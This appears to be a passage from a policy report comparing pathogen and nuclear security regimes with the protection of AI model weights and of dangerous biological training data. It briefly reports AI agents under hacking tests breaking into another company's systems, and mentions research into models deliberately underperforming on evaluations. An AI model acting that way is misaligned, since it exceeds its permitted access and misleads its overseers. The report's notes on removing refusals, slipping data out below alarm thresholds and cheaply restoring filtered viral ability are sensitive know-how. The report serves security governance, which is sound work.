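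Much the same failure could happen with AI training data. A company might remove the dangerous records from a dataset, test a sample of what is left, and then exempt the dataset from its handling rules. If the test missed some dangerous records, every later user would handle them without protection, as Dugway's customers did.

### Smallpox in a storeroom

Smallpox has the strictest rules of any pathogen. After its eradication, countries agreed to keep the virus at only two sites, now CDC in Atlanta and a Russian laboratory in Siberia. Yet on 1 July 2014, scientists clearing out a cold storage room on the NIH campus in Maryland found six sealed vials labelled "variola", the name of the smallpox virus. The vials dated from around the 1950s and were part of a forgotten collection of 327. CDC tested the six and found virus that could still grow in two.

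The room belonged to the Food and Drug Administration, which had taken over the laboratory from NIH in 1972. The collection stayed there, and later staff apparently did not know what it contained. The select agent rules on registration, inventory and security could not protect vials that nobody had listed. Inspectors check an organisation's records against its registered rooms, so they would have had no particular reason to search an old storeroom for a virus officially held hundreds of miles away.

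As far as anyone knows, nobody stole or opened any of the vials in that time, which was luck. When NIH searched its other laboratories that summer, it found more forgotten material, including ricin and plague bacteria. Such finds are fairly common. *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention Proposes Enhanced Reporting*, a summary of a proposed federal rule, mentions at least 100 discoveries of select agents in unregistered facilities since 2003.

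Forgotten copies are likely to be a larger problem for AI companies. Developers save many intermediate versions of a model during training, and making another copy takes one command. A company that wrote strict rules for its weights would first have to search old storage for copies its current staff didn't know about.

### Nuclear thefts by insiders

The public record contains about 20 cases of stolen or missing plutonium or highly enriched uranium, many of them from the former Soviet Union in the 1990s. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014), by Matthew Bunn of Harvard and Scott Sagan of Stanford, found that insiders had committed or assisted every nuclear theft whose circumstances are known.

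In 1992, Leonid Smirnov, an engineer at the Luch research institute near Moscow, stole about 1.5 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium over several months. He made more than 20 thefts, usually of 50 to 70 grams each. Luch's material accounting system allowed for a small percentage of the uranium to be lost as waste during processing, and Smirnov knew the allowance and stayed within it. Each theft fell in Category III, the lowest international category, but together they reached Category II. The institute never noticed the thefts, and police caught him by chance at a railway station because he was travelling with neighbours they suspected of stealing batteries.

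The following year a Russian naval officer and an accomplice stole about 4.5 kilograms of enriched uranium from a fuel store at a shipyard near Murmansk. The store had little security beyond a padlock. Guards discovered the theft within hours, but only because the thieves had left a door open. The police recovered the uranium months later, after one of the men asked a colleague to help him sell it.

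Both sites were much less secure than the American nuclear plants described earlier. The Soviet system had relied on guards, closed cities and fear of the secret police, and had kept accounts mainly to track production. When it collapsed, the remaining controls were often weak. These thefts therefore show what insiders can do when accounting is lax and guards are few, but they are weaker evidence of how well the strictest modern rules work.

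In the mid-1960s, the U.S. government also could not account for roughly 100 kilograms of highly enriched uranium at a fuel plant in Apollo, Pennsylvania. Some of it had stuck to equipment or gone out with the waste. Investigators have never settled whether someone stole the rest.

Bunn and Sagan present their lessons as ten mistakes to avoid. The first is to assume that serious insider threats exist only in other organisations. They also warn managers not to expect background checks to solve the problem, or colleagues to read warning signs correctly, and cite Ivins as a case where the signs were misread. Insiders know the security measures and can work around them, as Smirnov did with the waste allowance. Staff may ignore written rules, so an organisation has to check what they actually do. Insiders working together can defeat controls that would stop one person, including the two-person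 rule.

Their guide is a collection of failures and does not compare sites that followed its advice with sites that did not. It is good evidence that each mistake can happen, but it cannot show how often the mistakes lead to theft or how much a given remedy helps. Some lessons would apply to AI companies with little change. For instance, an engineer who knows how much outgoing data triggers an alarm could copy weights in pieces below that threshold, much as Smirnov took uranium.

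### What this evidence cannot show

The absence of reported thefts from select agent laboratories is weak evidence that nobody is stealing, because an inventory check would not detect a second culture grown in secret. Bunn has observed that owners had not noticed the loss of nearly all the stolen plutonium and highly enriched uranium that police have seized. If owners can miss the theft of material they can weigh, a low count of reported thefts is even less reliable for pathogens or files.

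Serious thefts are also so rare that a year without one may be due to chance. If thefts occurred at random, at an average of 1.5 a year, and laboratories detected every one, there would still be about a one in 20 chance of seeing none in either 2018 or 2024. A few years without a theft can rule out frequent theft, but not a rate of one every year or two, and a single theft could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

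The figures also leave out any thefts the rules prevented. Someone who wanted anthrax might have decided not to apply for a job because of the FBI check, or given up after seeing the locks and alarms. The 18 people barred in 2024 are a poor measure of prevented thefts, because nobody knows whether any of them would have misused an agent. Studies of vetting in other fields have tried to answer a similar question.

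A fair test would compare similar laboratories with and without the rules, but every American laboratory that keeps select agents must follow them. Hospitals that come across an agent by accident are a poor comparison because they do different work. Comparing the years before and after 2003 doesn't help much either, because the anthrax letters changed security, funding and public attention at the same time as the law. Reporting changed as well, so records from before the programme are not a reliable baseline.

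Official performance measures often track something easier to count than how well the rules work. The Federal Select Agent Program reported that it issued 164 final inspection reports in 2025, 88% of them within its target of 30 business days. Prompt reports help laboratories fix problems sooner, but the 88% figure does not measure how many problems the inspectors missed.

RAND found the same shortage of evidence when it looked for lessons for AI. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone et al., 2025) examined seven American security regimes, in sectors including nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and drew on interviews with experts. It found that regimes achieve less compliance when their leadership, requirements, checks or penalties are weak, but it lacked the data to say which regime provides the best security. It rates the security of four possible approaches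 for AI from low to high, based on judgements about each approach's legal powers, coverage and incentives.

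## How can model weights be graded by hazard?

A chemical shipper judges separately how dangerous a drum's contents are and how strong the drum has to be. Companies that hold model weights need to make both judgements too, but people often confuse them because both are called "levels". A hazard grade describes what someone who had the model could do with it, and a protection grade describes which attackers would probably fail to steal it. A chess program in an underground vault has low hazard and high protection, while a model that can coach a novice through making a nerve agent has high hazard and, if it is stored on an employee's laptop, low protection.

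Anthropic's original AI Safety Levels combined the hazard and protection scales, as biosafety levels do. RAND's Security Levels grade only protection. RAND points out that they do not determine how much security a given model needs, so someone still has to decide which abilities call for which protection.

### How RAND graded protection

RAND started with the ways an attacker could get at model weights. Its team interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies, and listed 38 methods. Many are ordinary, such as cracking a password or exploiting software that nobody has updated. Others involve people or force, such as bribing an employee, getting an accomplice hired or sending in an armed team. A few are specific to AI, such as distillation, which means training a new model on the answers of an existing one. Attackers have already used the vast majority of the 38 somewhere,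 and some are cheap. For example, a $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a computer.

The team then defined five classes of attacker by the skill and resources behind a single operation. For each class and method, experts rated from 1 to 5 how likely one attempt would be to succeed against an average technology company. Defences against a method belong in the Security Level for the weakest class that scores above 1 with it, and in all higher levels. Eight of the 38 methods are probably beyond the bottom three classes but feasible for the top two, so a company could meet SL3 without defending against them.

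| Level | Attackers it should probably stop | Some of the measures it adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Access controls and logs; multifactor authentication; basic security instruction for staff |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, never on personal devices; monitoring of copies; guarded data centres; outside security reviews |
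| SL3 | Crime syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies and insiders | Access only through software that makes copying hard; approval by more than one person; insider threat programme; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Isolated storage; output limits built into hardware; encryption of weights even while in use; occasional integrity tests of staff; four independent layers |
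| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network; supervision of everyone with access; hardware and software from extremely reliable sources only; eight independent layers |

For handlers, the biggest change comes between SL2 and SL3. SL2 does not address insider threats, although RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. The main SL3 measures against them are to give fewer people access to the weights and to make the weights harder to copy through the software those people use. The same measures help against an outsider who has taken over an employee's account.

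RAND offers the levels as rough guidance, not a compliance standard. The scores approximate the centre of expert opinion but are not true averages. RAND's experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought nothing could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. In 2024, RAND judged that no company could yet reach SL5 and that some of the necessary work might take years.

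A company also can't make up for a weakness in one area with extra effort in another. It might encrypt its main copy of the weights well and still lose them through a second, less secure copy, much as the smallpox rules failed to protect vials in a storeroom that nobody had listed.

### What triggers stronger protection?

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy bases stronger protection on what a model can do. A model would cross one threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as science undergraduates, make and use known chemical or biological weapons. A higher threshold covers models that could replace the few world-class specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon. A model would cross another threshold, for automating AI research, if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive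 cost, or if AI had apparently doubled the pace of progress.

No particular test score triggers any of these. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, so the decision is a matter of judgement.

The policy also separates Anthropic's own commitments from its recommendations for the whole industry. For both weapons thresholds, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as those it introduced for AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). For models that could help create new weapons, it recommends industry-wide security roughly in line with RAND's SL4, but does not commit to reaching that level alone. It argues that if careful developers paused to build defences while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. This argument is reasonable for pausing but less convincing for security, because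 a company's security measures protect its own weights whatever its rivals do, although they do cost money and slow research.

Anthropic's recommendations on insiders are strictest at the research-automation threshold. It wants developers who reach that threshold to show that even malicious employees with the most access, including the chief executive, could not get significant help in causing a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to log all critical development work at that stage and use AI to search the logs for worrying behaviour by people or AI systems.

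OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 grades models by hazard as High or Critical. A High model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and a Critical model creates a new kind of threat. OpenAI dropped its former "low" and "medium" grades because they played no part in its decisions. It applies the two grades to biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. High models need adequate safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development.

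For High models, the framework requires strict need-to-know access, multifactor authentication, access logs and regular outside audits. The company's threat analysis must cover internal as well as external adversaries. The framework has no matching list for Critical models, which OpenAI did not have at the time. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising the framework.

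On 1 September, Astra became the first model to receive the Critical grade, for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model qualifies for that grade if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a single high-level instruction.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have been trained on some of the answers, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently, all in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did far better on this test than OpenAI's previous model and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate expert-led assessments, it broke out of a hardened browser and gained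 full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI based the grade on all of this evidence.

Google DeepMind links the two scales most directly. The 2025 versions of its Frontier Safety Framework recommended a RAND level for each dangerous capability: SL2 for a model that gives substantial help with weapons of mass destruction, SL3 for one that greatly accelerates AI research, and SL4 for one that can fully automate it. The company runs early-warning tests meant to flag a model before it reaches one of these capabilities. RAND's SL2 doesn't cover insiders, so a company could follow the weapons recommendation exactly without planning for a dishonest employee.

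### Which Security Level do companies reach?

Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 measures in May 2025 with the release of Claude Opus 4. It announced more than 100 security controls, including two-person approval for access to weights, a restriction on staff computers to run only approved programs, and limits on how fast data can leave the secure systems. The controls were aimed mainly at skilled attackers without state backing. About a week before the release, the company had changed its policy so that ASL-3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders, including employees with access to the systems that process weights. The ASL-3 requirements were therefore less strict than those of RAND's SL3, at least on insiders.

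OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European rules, lists similar safeguards for the company's unreleased weights. OpenAI encrypts the weights in storage and in transit, requires more than one person to approve access and keeps detailed logs. It also limits how fast authorised staff can access the model's parameters through an interface, screens employees and contractors, and monitors its network for unusual activity. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company began adding isolated testing environments and stronger encryption of weights while developing Astra.

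Neither company assigns itself a RAND level in these documents. Several of the measures they describe belong to SL3, including approval by more than one person and OpenAI's restricted interfaces. Neither mentions encryption of weights while in use or output limits built into hardware, two of the main SL4 measures. OpenAI says its list is incomplete, so it may have more measures than it describes. Both companies appear to have a good part of SL3 in place, but neither has shown that it meets SL4. This evidence comes almost entirely from the companies themselves, and outsiders have checked little of it.

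A 2026 failure at OpenAI suggests a further reason for caution. AI agents that the company was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI later concluded that the safeguards on its commercial products at the time would have prevented the break-in. It paused some frontier training for two weeks to strengthen isolation, network controls and monitoring.

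Nobody stole weights in that incident, but it shows that safeguards can be weaker in a company's research systems than in its products. RAND lists five settings in which weights need protection: training, research, internal use, public services and other organisations' machines. If an attacker can choose among them, the company's real security level is that of the weakest setting.

### Grading five files from one model

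Suppose a company trains a model with a trillion weights, and tests show that it can give a novice serious help in making a known biological weapon. The model would be High under OpenAI's framework, and the company's own rules require SL3 protection for High models. The company's servers also hold an early checkpoint, a compressed copy, a smaller model trained on the large model's answers, and a version without safeguards.

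The finished model is graded High even if it refuses every question about pathogens, because a thief can train away its refusals. OpenAI already accounts for this by testing a version of the model that almost never refuses.

The version without safeguards is High for the same reason. Its missing refusals don't raise its grade, because refusals didn't count toward the original grade, but it needs tighter rules on use. To misuse the finished model, someone must copy it or get around its refusals, whereas anyone who can query this version may get a dangerous answer. The company should restrict who may query it as well as who may read its weights. Companies can't always avoid having such a version, because a thorough hazard test may require one.

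Quantisation compresses a model by storing each weight less precisely. Going from 16 bits per weight to four shrinks the trillion-weight model from two terabytes to half a terabyte. The compressed copy usually keeps most of the original's abilities, so it should keep the High label unless the company tests that exact copy and finds otherwise. It is also easier to steal, because sending it over a one-gigabit connection would take just over an hour, compared with about four and a half hours for the full model. SL3 protection may therefore need stricter monitoring for the compressed copy, even though its hazard is the same or slightly lower.

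The early checkpoint is a copy of the weights the company saved during training. It may fail the weapons test today, but a thief could continue the training. Suppose the full run cost $100 million, spread evenly over time. A thief with a checkpoint from 10% of the way through would need about $90 million to finish the run, plus suitable data and code. With a checkpoint from the 95% mark, finishing would cost about $5 million. The later checkpoint should be graded High whatever its own test results. The earlier one could have a lower grade, as long as the company considers what the likeliest thieves could afford.

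The smaller model is the hardest to grade. It contains none of the original weights, and its abilities depend on its own starting point and the answers used to train it. If the company trained it on a million replies about refunds, it probably has no dangerous abilities. If the replies explained how to troubleshoot virus cultures, it might be nearly as capable as the original in the one area that matters. The company should treat it as High until someone tests it, then give it the grade the test supports.

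Distillation also bypasses controls on the weights, because anyone who can collect enough of a model's answers can attempt it without access to the weights. OpenAI's *Security* news page lists a September 2026 post about disrupting a coordinated campaign of this kind. An outsider's model can gain the original's abilities without carrying its label, so the company also has to watch for bulk collection of answers.

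All five cases fit the rule that a new file takes the grade of the model it came from until a test of that file justifies a lower one. The reverse rule, that anything made from a safe model is safe, is much less reliable. OpenAI ordinarily requires no extra measures when it distils, fine-tunes or compresses a model that it has found to be below High, unless it has reason to expect a significant gain in ability. This makes sense for compression, which adds no knowledge. But a few days of fine-tuning on virology data could push a model just below the threshold over it, so somebody has to check the new data before the fine-tuned model inherits the old grade. The select agent rules take the same approach to a weakened strain that someone makes virulent again.

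Each part of a model should also keep the model's label. Companies split large models across many machines. If a model is split into eight pieces, one piece is almost useless alone, but someone who collected all eight would have the whole model, just as Leonid Smirnov's small thefts of uranium added up to an amount in a larger category. A table of the model's test scores or the invoice for its training contains no weights, so it should not be labeled High. If a company labels everything from a High project as High, staff will soon stop taking the label seriously.

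### Handling a model before anyone has tested it

One objection to grading models by hazard is that a company learns how hazardous a model is only after training and testing it. By then engineers have been copying checkpoints between machines for months, and the most important thefts may already have happened. Hospital laboratories have the same problem when a patient's sample turns out to contain a select agent.

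When a model's hazard is uncertain, the usual approach is to give it the stricter grade provisionally. RAND suggests that companies could protect potentially risky models by default until they have assessed them. OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence. Anthropic similarly placed Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections before it had established that the model needed them.

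Astra is a useful test of this approach. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical grade for the model. By then it was already tightening controls on Astra's development. The confirmed grade followed 25 days later. Without the provisional step, Astra would have remained under weaker rules during that time while OpenAI gathered evidence that the model was dangerous.

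The provisional grade has to come early, though, because some protection takes a long time to build. A company can add a second approval to its access system in days, but it can't rebuild a data centre to SL4 in the three and a half weeks between OpenAI's two announcements. It therefore needs to forecast the model's abilities before training starts, and should delay the run if adequate protection won't be ready by the time the model reaches them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* moved in this direction in September 2026, arguing that companies should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) before continuing it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, adds one review before a model moves from research to use by staff and another before release. Each of these reviews would be a good time to check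 the file's label.

Strict handling by default slows work and uses extra computing power. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its safeguards, and Constantin put the computing overhead of its new monitoring at about 20%. A company can reduce these burdens by applying the strict default only to models that could plausibly cross a threshold. For instance, a small model that uses a familiar method and much less computing power than one already found harmless could start at a lower grade. A new model that the company expects to be its most capable yet should start at a higher one.

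Testing may not end the uncertainty either. OpenAI treats the results of any single round of tests as a lower bound on a model's abilities, because people keep finding better ways to use models. It is also studying whether models might deliberately underperform in tests. So a model's success at a dangerous task is better evidence of its abilities than a failure. When results are as ambiguous as those Anthropic reported for biology in February 2026, a provisional grade could last for most of the model's commercial life. That is a weakness of the approach, but a company that lowers a grade on ambiguous evidence risks repeating Dugway's mistake of trusting a test that could easily miss the danger.

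### When open models catch up

RAND sees no value in securing particular copies of a model once its developer has published it. Critics can extend this point to closed models. If a free model with the same dangerous ability appears nine months after a closed one, they can argue that the company's secure storage and vetting, which also reduced productivity, delayed access to that ability by only nine months.

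Those months may still be valuable if defenders can use them. OpenAI said it was reporting the two unknown V8 flaws that Astra had found to V8's maintainers. It planned to open the model's advanced cybersecurity abilities to testers first and then more widely for defensive work. A later open model cannot exploit the flaws that defenders fix in that time. The same delay probably helps less in biology, because new vaccines and protective equipment usually take longer to develop and distribute than a software update.

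The delay also depends on how well the closed model's developer guards its weights. A thief could publish them or use them to train a competing model, which might cut the delay from nine months to one. Handling rules can therefore affect when open models arrive. Although it is a weak argument against ever imposing grades, the objection is a good reason to lower them over time.

OpenAI has a procedure that could be used for this. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce its own requirements in the same area of ability. It must first rigorously confirm the release and judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

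The last condition is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, but it does little when a rival's model is openly released. A published model has no protection against theft, so almost any security on OpenAI's weights would be stricter. That leaves the judgement about overall risk as the main safeguard, and the company that makes it would benefit from looser rules. Anthropic has a partial check on a related decision. If it wants to go ahead with a risky model largely because rivals' models already pose similar risks, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve.

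A more careful procedure would first test the open model the same way as the closed one, with its refusals removed and some fine-tuning for the dangerous task. General benchmarks aren't enough, because a model can match another at mathematics and programming while knowing much less about pathogens. The company would then lower the grade only for the ability the open model had matched. If the closed model was High in both biology and cybersecurity, and the open one matched it only in biology, the closed model's weights would stay High for cybersecurity and keep their SL3 protection.

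Someone outside the team that wants easier access should approve the downgrade. They should also check whether the old weights would help a thief build a better model, since a company often develops its next model from its last one. The company would still need its protected machines for the next model, so lowering one file's grade may save less money than it first appears.

After a company lowers the hazard grade of a model's weights, staff may copy the file to ordinary servers, laptops and a contractor's cloud account. If someone later finds a technique that draws a new dangerous ability out of the weights, the company can quickly restore the higher grade, but that will protect only the copies it can still find.

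## How can dangerous training data be graded and used?

A company can grade model weights by testing what the model does, but anyone grading a dataset has to predict what a model would learn from it. In February 2026, Bloomfield and colleagues proposed five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs), which rank pathogen data by how much it could add to abilities such as designing a more transmissible virus. That same month, Bloomfield, Black and colleagues (2026) argued for data controls in a *Science* paper, *Biological data governance in an age of AI*.

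### Five levels of pathogen data

| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Who may use it | Some of the measures it adds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below; this covers the vast majority of biological data | Anyone | Optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in the genomes and proteins of viruses that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants, fungi and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus) | Users with managed access | Access logs; limits on bulk downloads; alerts for unusual behaviour |
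| BDL-2 | How viruses from families that could cause animal pandemics cross between species, survive in the environment or escape detection | Users with an accredited identity | Hardware keys; hidden marks that help trace a leaked copy |
| BDL-3 | How viruses from families likely to infect humans spread, cause disease, evade immunity or resist treatment | Users with approval for a particular use | A trusted research environment; checks on typing and mouse movements; decoy records |
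| BDL-4 | How variants of potential pandemic viruses become more transmissible, more virulent or better at evading immunity than the natural strains | Users who pass screening beforehand | Facial recognition; misuse detection shared between institutions |

The technical measures accumulate, so a BDL-3 dataset also gets the logs and hardware keys of the lower levels.

Data about one virus can fall into several levels. Suppose a team finds a new coronavirus in bats. Its genome, as a plain string of letters, would be BDL-1. Measurements of which animals' cells it can enter would probably be BDL-2, and measurements of how well it evades human antibodies would be BDL-3. Data on variants that spread better than the natural virus would be BDL-4. The higher levels mostly contain functional data, which links a sequence to what the virus does. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that a model can't easily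 infer these links from sequences alone, because cells and whole organisms are too complex.

The levels are named after biosafety levels but, according to the paper, are otherwise unrelated to them. For example, laboratories handle live Ebola virus at BSL-4, while its plain genome would be BDL-1, so a biosafety officer who assumed that the numbers matched would restrict the wrong files.

The scheme would apply only to newly created data. The lead scientist would grade a dataset before collecting it, and an institutional or regional committee would check the grade by a fixed deadline. Congress would create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the rules and review the most worrying kinds of experiment. Private laboratories would have to follow the same rules as laboratories with government grants. Many American research policies do not require this.

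Bloomfield and colleagues want the rules to be clear enough that different committees would treat similar datasets alike. They criticise existing federal policy for requiring scientists to judge whether a dangerous result is "reasonably anticipated", but their own definitions of BDL-1 to BDL-4 use the same phrase. They expect the Board to replace that phrase with lists of viral families, data types and quantities. Without those lists, committees would struggle to distinguish BDL-3 from BDL-4, since both include laboratory tests of transmissibility, virulence and immune evasion.

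### What a model loses without viral data

Grading data this way makes sense only if a model needs particular data to gain a particular ability. Some of the best evidence on this comes from two groups of developers that left viruses out of their training data as a precaution.

ESM3 is a family of protein-design models from the company EvolutionaryScale. In the supplement to *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model*, Hayes, Rao and colleagues (2025) explain how they prepared ESM3-open, a version with 1.4 billion parameters (weights) that researchers can download. They listed about four million viral sequences, along with sequences from organisms on the select agent list, and removed the 10.6 million sequences in the training data that closely resembled an entry. For comparison, they also trained a model on unfiltered data with the same computing power.

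Both models then predicted how mutations would affect proteins, and the team compared the predictions with laboratory measurements. A score of 1 means a model ranked the mutations in the same order as the laboratory did, and 0 means no relationship. Across 28 sets of viral measurements, filtering lowered the average score from 0.28 to 0.17, which is about as well as a simple table of how often evolution swaps one amino acid for another does. Across 189 other sets, the score fell only from 0.46 to 0.45. However, filtering had much less effect on predictions of the shapes of viral proteins, where accuracy fell from 0.60 to 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1.

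The Arc Institute and its partners trained Evo 2, a DNA model, on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA but left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, by Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, found no correlation between the model's predictions and the measured fitness of proteins from human viruses, and attempts to make it generate such proteins gave essentially random results. The paper reports no comparison with an unfiltered Evo 2, so it is unclear how much of this weakness came from the missing data.

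Anyone can download Evo 2 and train it further, and its developers warned that this might undo the precaution. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, tested the warning on the seven-billion-parameter version. They fine-tuned one copy on the genomes of 110 harmful human viruses and kept 12 other viral genomes for testing. As a control, they fine-tuned another copy on the genomes of 181 viruses that infect only bacteria.

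Perplexity is roughly the number of letters a model is choosing between at each step. DNA has four letters, so a perplexity of 4 is no better than guessing. On the 12 unseen viruses, the original model had a median perplexity of 3.83, the fine-tuned control 3.73 and the copy fine-tuned on human viruses 3.55. The difference between the two fine-tuned copies was not statistically significant.

The copy trained on human viruses also became slightly better at recognising mutations that help SARS-CoV-2 evade antibodies, although its training data did not include that virus. Given one such mutation and one ordinary one, it would rank the pair correctly about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and about 80% for EVEscape, a specialised tool. The team did not test whether the model could generate viral genomes. They also had to shorten the stretch of DNA the model could process at once,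 which may have reduced its performance. The study shows that fine-tuning can restore some ability, though it restored little here.

A larger experiment in October 2026 found a much fuller recovery. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained protein models from scratch in five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. At each size, they compared a model trained on viral proteins with others trained without them. At the largest size, leaving out all viral proteins lowered the average score for viral mutations by 0.124 and left the score for other proteins about the same. The gap grew with model size because the unfiltered models improved faster on viruses.

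The team then trained the filtered models on the missing proteins, which restored almost all of the lost performance. Even the most expensive recovery cost $47 to $79 in computing time. This excludes the work of finding suitable sequences, but most of those are public. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) also reports that models can quickly regain excluded knowledge.

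Filtering mostly damaged predictions about retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. Predictions about the influenza family hardly changed, with an average loss of 0.018 across nine sets of measurements. The unfiltered model may already have been poor at these predictions, or the filtered model may have learned nearly as much from other proteins. Either way, a developer can't assume that removing a virus from the data removes the model's ability to predict that virus's mutations.

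The Evo 2 fine-tuning study has six authors, all of whom also worked on the BDL proposal and two of whom worked on the October study. The ESM3 comparison, by a separate team, supports the same conclusion, but more independent tests would be useful before a government relied on these results to set legal grades.

### One researcher's request

At BDL-3 and BDL-4, researchers would work in a trusted research environment, a secure computing facility where approved users run their code on the data and can take out only checked results. OpenSAFELY in England and several other services already let researchers analyse health records this way. These services typically organise their controls under the "Five Safes": safe people, safe projects, safe data, safe settings and safe outputs.

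Suppose a university virologist wants to train a model that predicts which new variants an existing vaccine would still work against. Training it requires BDL-3 measurements of how mutations affect antibodies.

**People.** The virologist proves their identity, and the university signs an agreement that makes both responsible for how they use the data. Some environments also require a course in biosecurity and in how released results can reveal confidential data.

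**Projects.** The application describes the model and its purpose. A reviewer checks that the project serves the public and isn't unduly dangerous. Approval covers only that project, so the virologist would have to apply again to study how the same virus spreads.

The facility supplies only the variables the project needs. Where possible, it provides numerical summaries of the sequences instead of the raw sequences, because the raw sequences would be more useful to someone who wanted to rebuild the virus.

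**Settings.** The virologist sends in code, which runs on isolated machines that accept no connections from the internet. The facility controls which software the virologist can install, provides the processors for training and logs every job.

**Outputs.** When training finishes, the virologist asks to export the results. A human checker looks for anything that could help someone make a more dangerous virus. The checker might release the model's average accuracy and a chart of how well the vaccine holds up overall, but should withhold a ranked list of the mutations most likely to defeat it. The vaccine's manufacturer may need that list, but its scientists could apply to read it inside the environment. This would be slower than emailing the list but would keep it out of a journal's public appendix.

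The virologist would also like to take the trained model out of the environment. Bloomfield and colleagues would bar the export of raw weights when a model has been trained on high-hazard data, because exporting them would release the capability the model gained from that data, even if the data stayed inside. The weights may also reveal the data itself, because models can memorise parts of their training data. *Training-Data Extraction from Genomic Language Models* (2026) tests whether Evo 2 reproduces sequences from its training data.

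The paper does not tie the ban to a particular BDL. It also suggests safety tests and conditions of use for exported models, so it apparently allows for some exports. A sensible rule would keep the virologist's model inside until tests showed that it couldn't help someone design an escape variant. That would be difficult to show for a model whose purpose is to recognise such variants.

If the weights stay inside the facility, other scientists could still send questions to the model and receive answers that the facility has checked. This is managed access, in which the operator decides who may use a tool and for what. It is particularly important for biological models because, as *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) points out, they cannot detect a user's intent or refuse a request. Unlike a chatbot, which may decline to help with a weapon, a protein model scores any sequence it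 receives.

Some tools already have a weak version of managed access. EvolutionaryScale's *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1* tells visitors to log in and review the conditions before they can download ESM3-open. This discourages casual misuse and creates a record of who took a copy. A hosted service gives the operator much more control, but the operator must pay for servers and staff for as long as anyone wants to use the model, which few university laboratories could afford.

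The trusted research environment would also be expensive. Existing ones have worked for health statistics but are unproven for large AI training runs, which need costly processors. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to pay for a shared platform so that small laboratories can comply. They also admit that it may be impossible to keep sensitive data hidden from the facility's own administrators, so they would need at least as much vetting as the virologist.

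### Objections to the levels

The most basic objection is that restricting access to functional data achieves little if a model can learn what makes a virus dangerous from plain sequences. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that several existing models predict viral fitness from sequences alone, and say they would have to revise the scheme if models generalised well enough.

Experiments by Maiwald and colleagues partly support both sides. When they removed only some virus families from the training data, a 650-million-parameter model mostly lost performance on those families and kept it on the others. This suggests that controls on one family's data could limit a model's ability with that family without harming research on the rest. But fine-tuning a filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, which the filter had allowed, raised its score for viral mutations from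 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of its original gap with the unfiltered model. The same fine-tuning also improved the unfiltered model, so the filtered one remained behind.

These results mostly concern sequences, which the scheme puts at BDL-1. They provide less evidence about whether functional data belongs at BDL-3 or BDL-4. Testing that would require training matched models with and without the functional data, probably inside a trusted research environment because the better model could be dangerous.

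The controls could also slow the response to an outbreak. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post from the University of Virginia, discusses a scenario in which the levels were in force in January 2020. Scientists shared the first SARS-CoV-2 genome openly on 10 January. Within weeks, laboratories around the world were studying how the virus's spike protein attached to human cells, and vaccine developers had chosen their candidates before WHO declared a pandemic in March. Much of the spike research would probably have been classed as BDL-3 or BDL-4.

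To address this, the proposal includes an exception for outbreaks. In *Science*, the authors suggest expert panels that could lift restrictions on relevant data, and their longer paper says policymakers should lift them for a "significant and ongoing" outbreak. In January 2020, however, nobody knew how significant the COVID-19 outbreak would become. A panel would have had to meet and decide while the evidence was unclear, and the blog post argues that even a modest delay could have held up vaccines and tests.

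An automatic exception would be faster. For example, the rules could suspend restrictions on a virus as soon as health authorities confirmed that it was spreading between people, and leave the panel to decide whether to restore them. But restoring them would do little about data that laboratories had already published. A safer version would give immediate access to vaccine developers and public health laboratories that had qualified in advance, and publish only the genome and whatever else doctors needed. This would miss useful ideas from scientists outside the approved group, which is a real loss in the first weeks of a pandemic.

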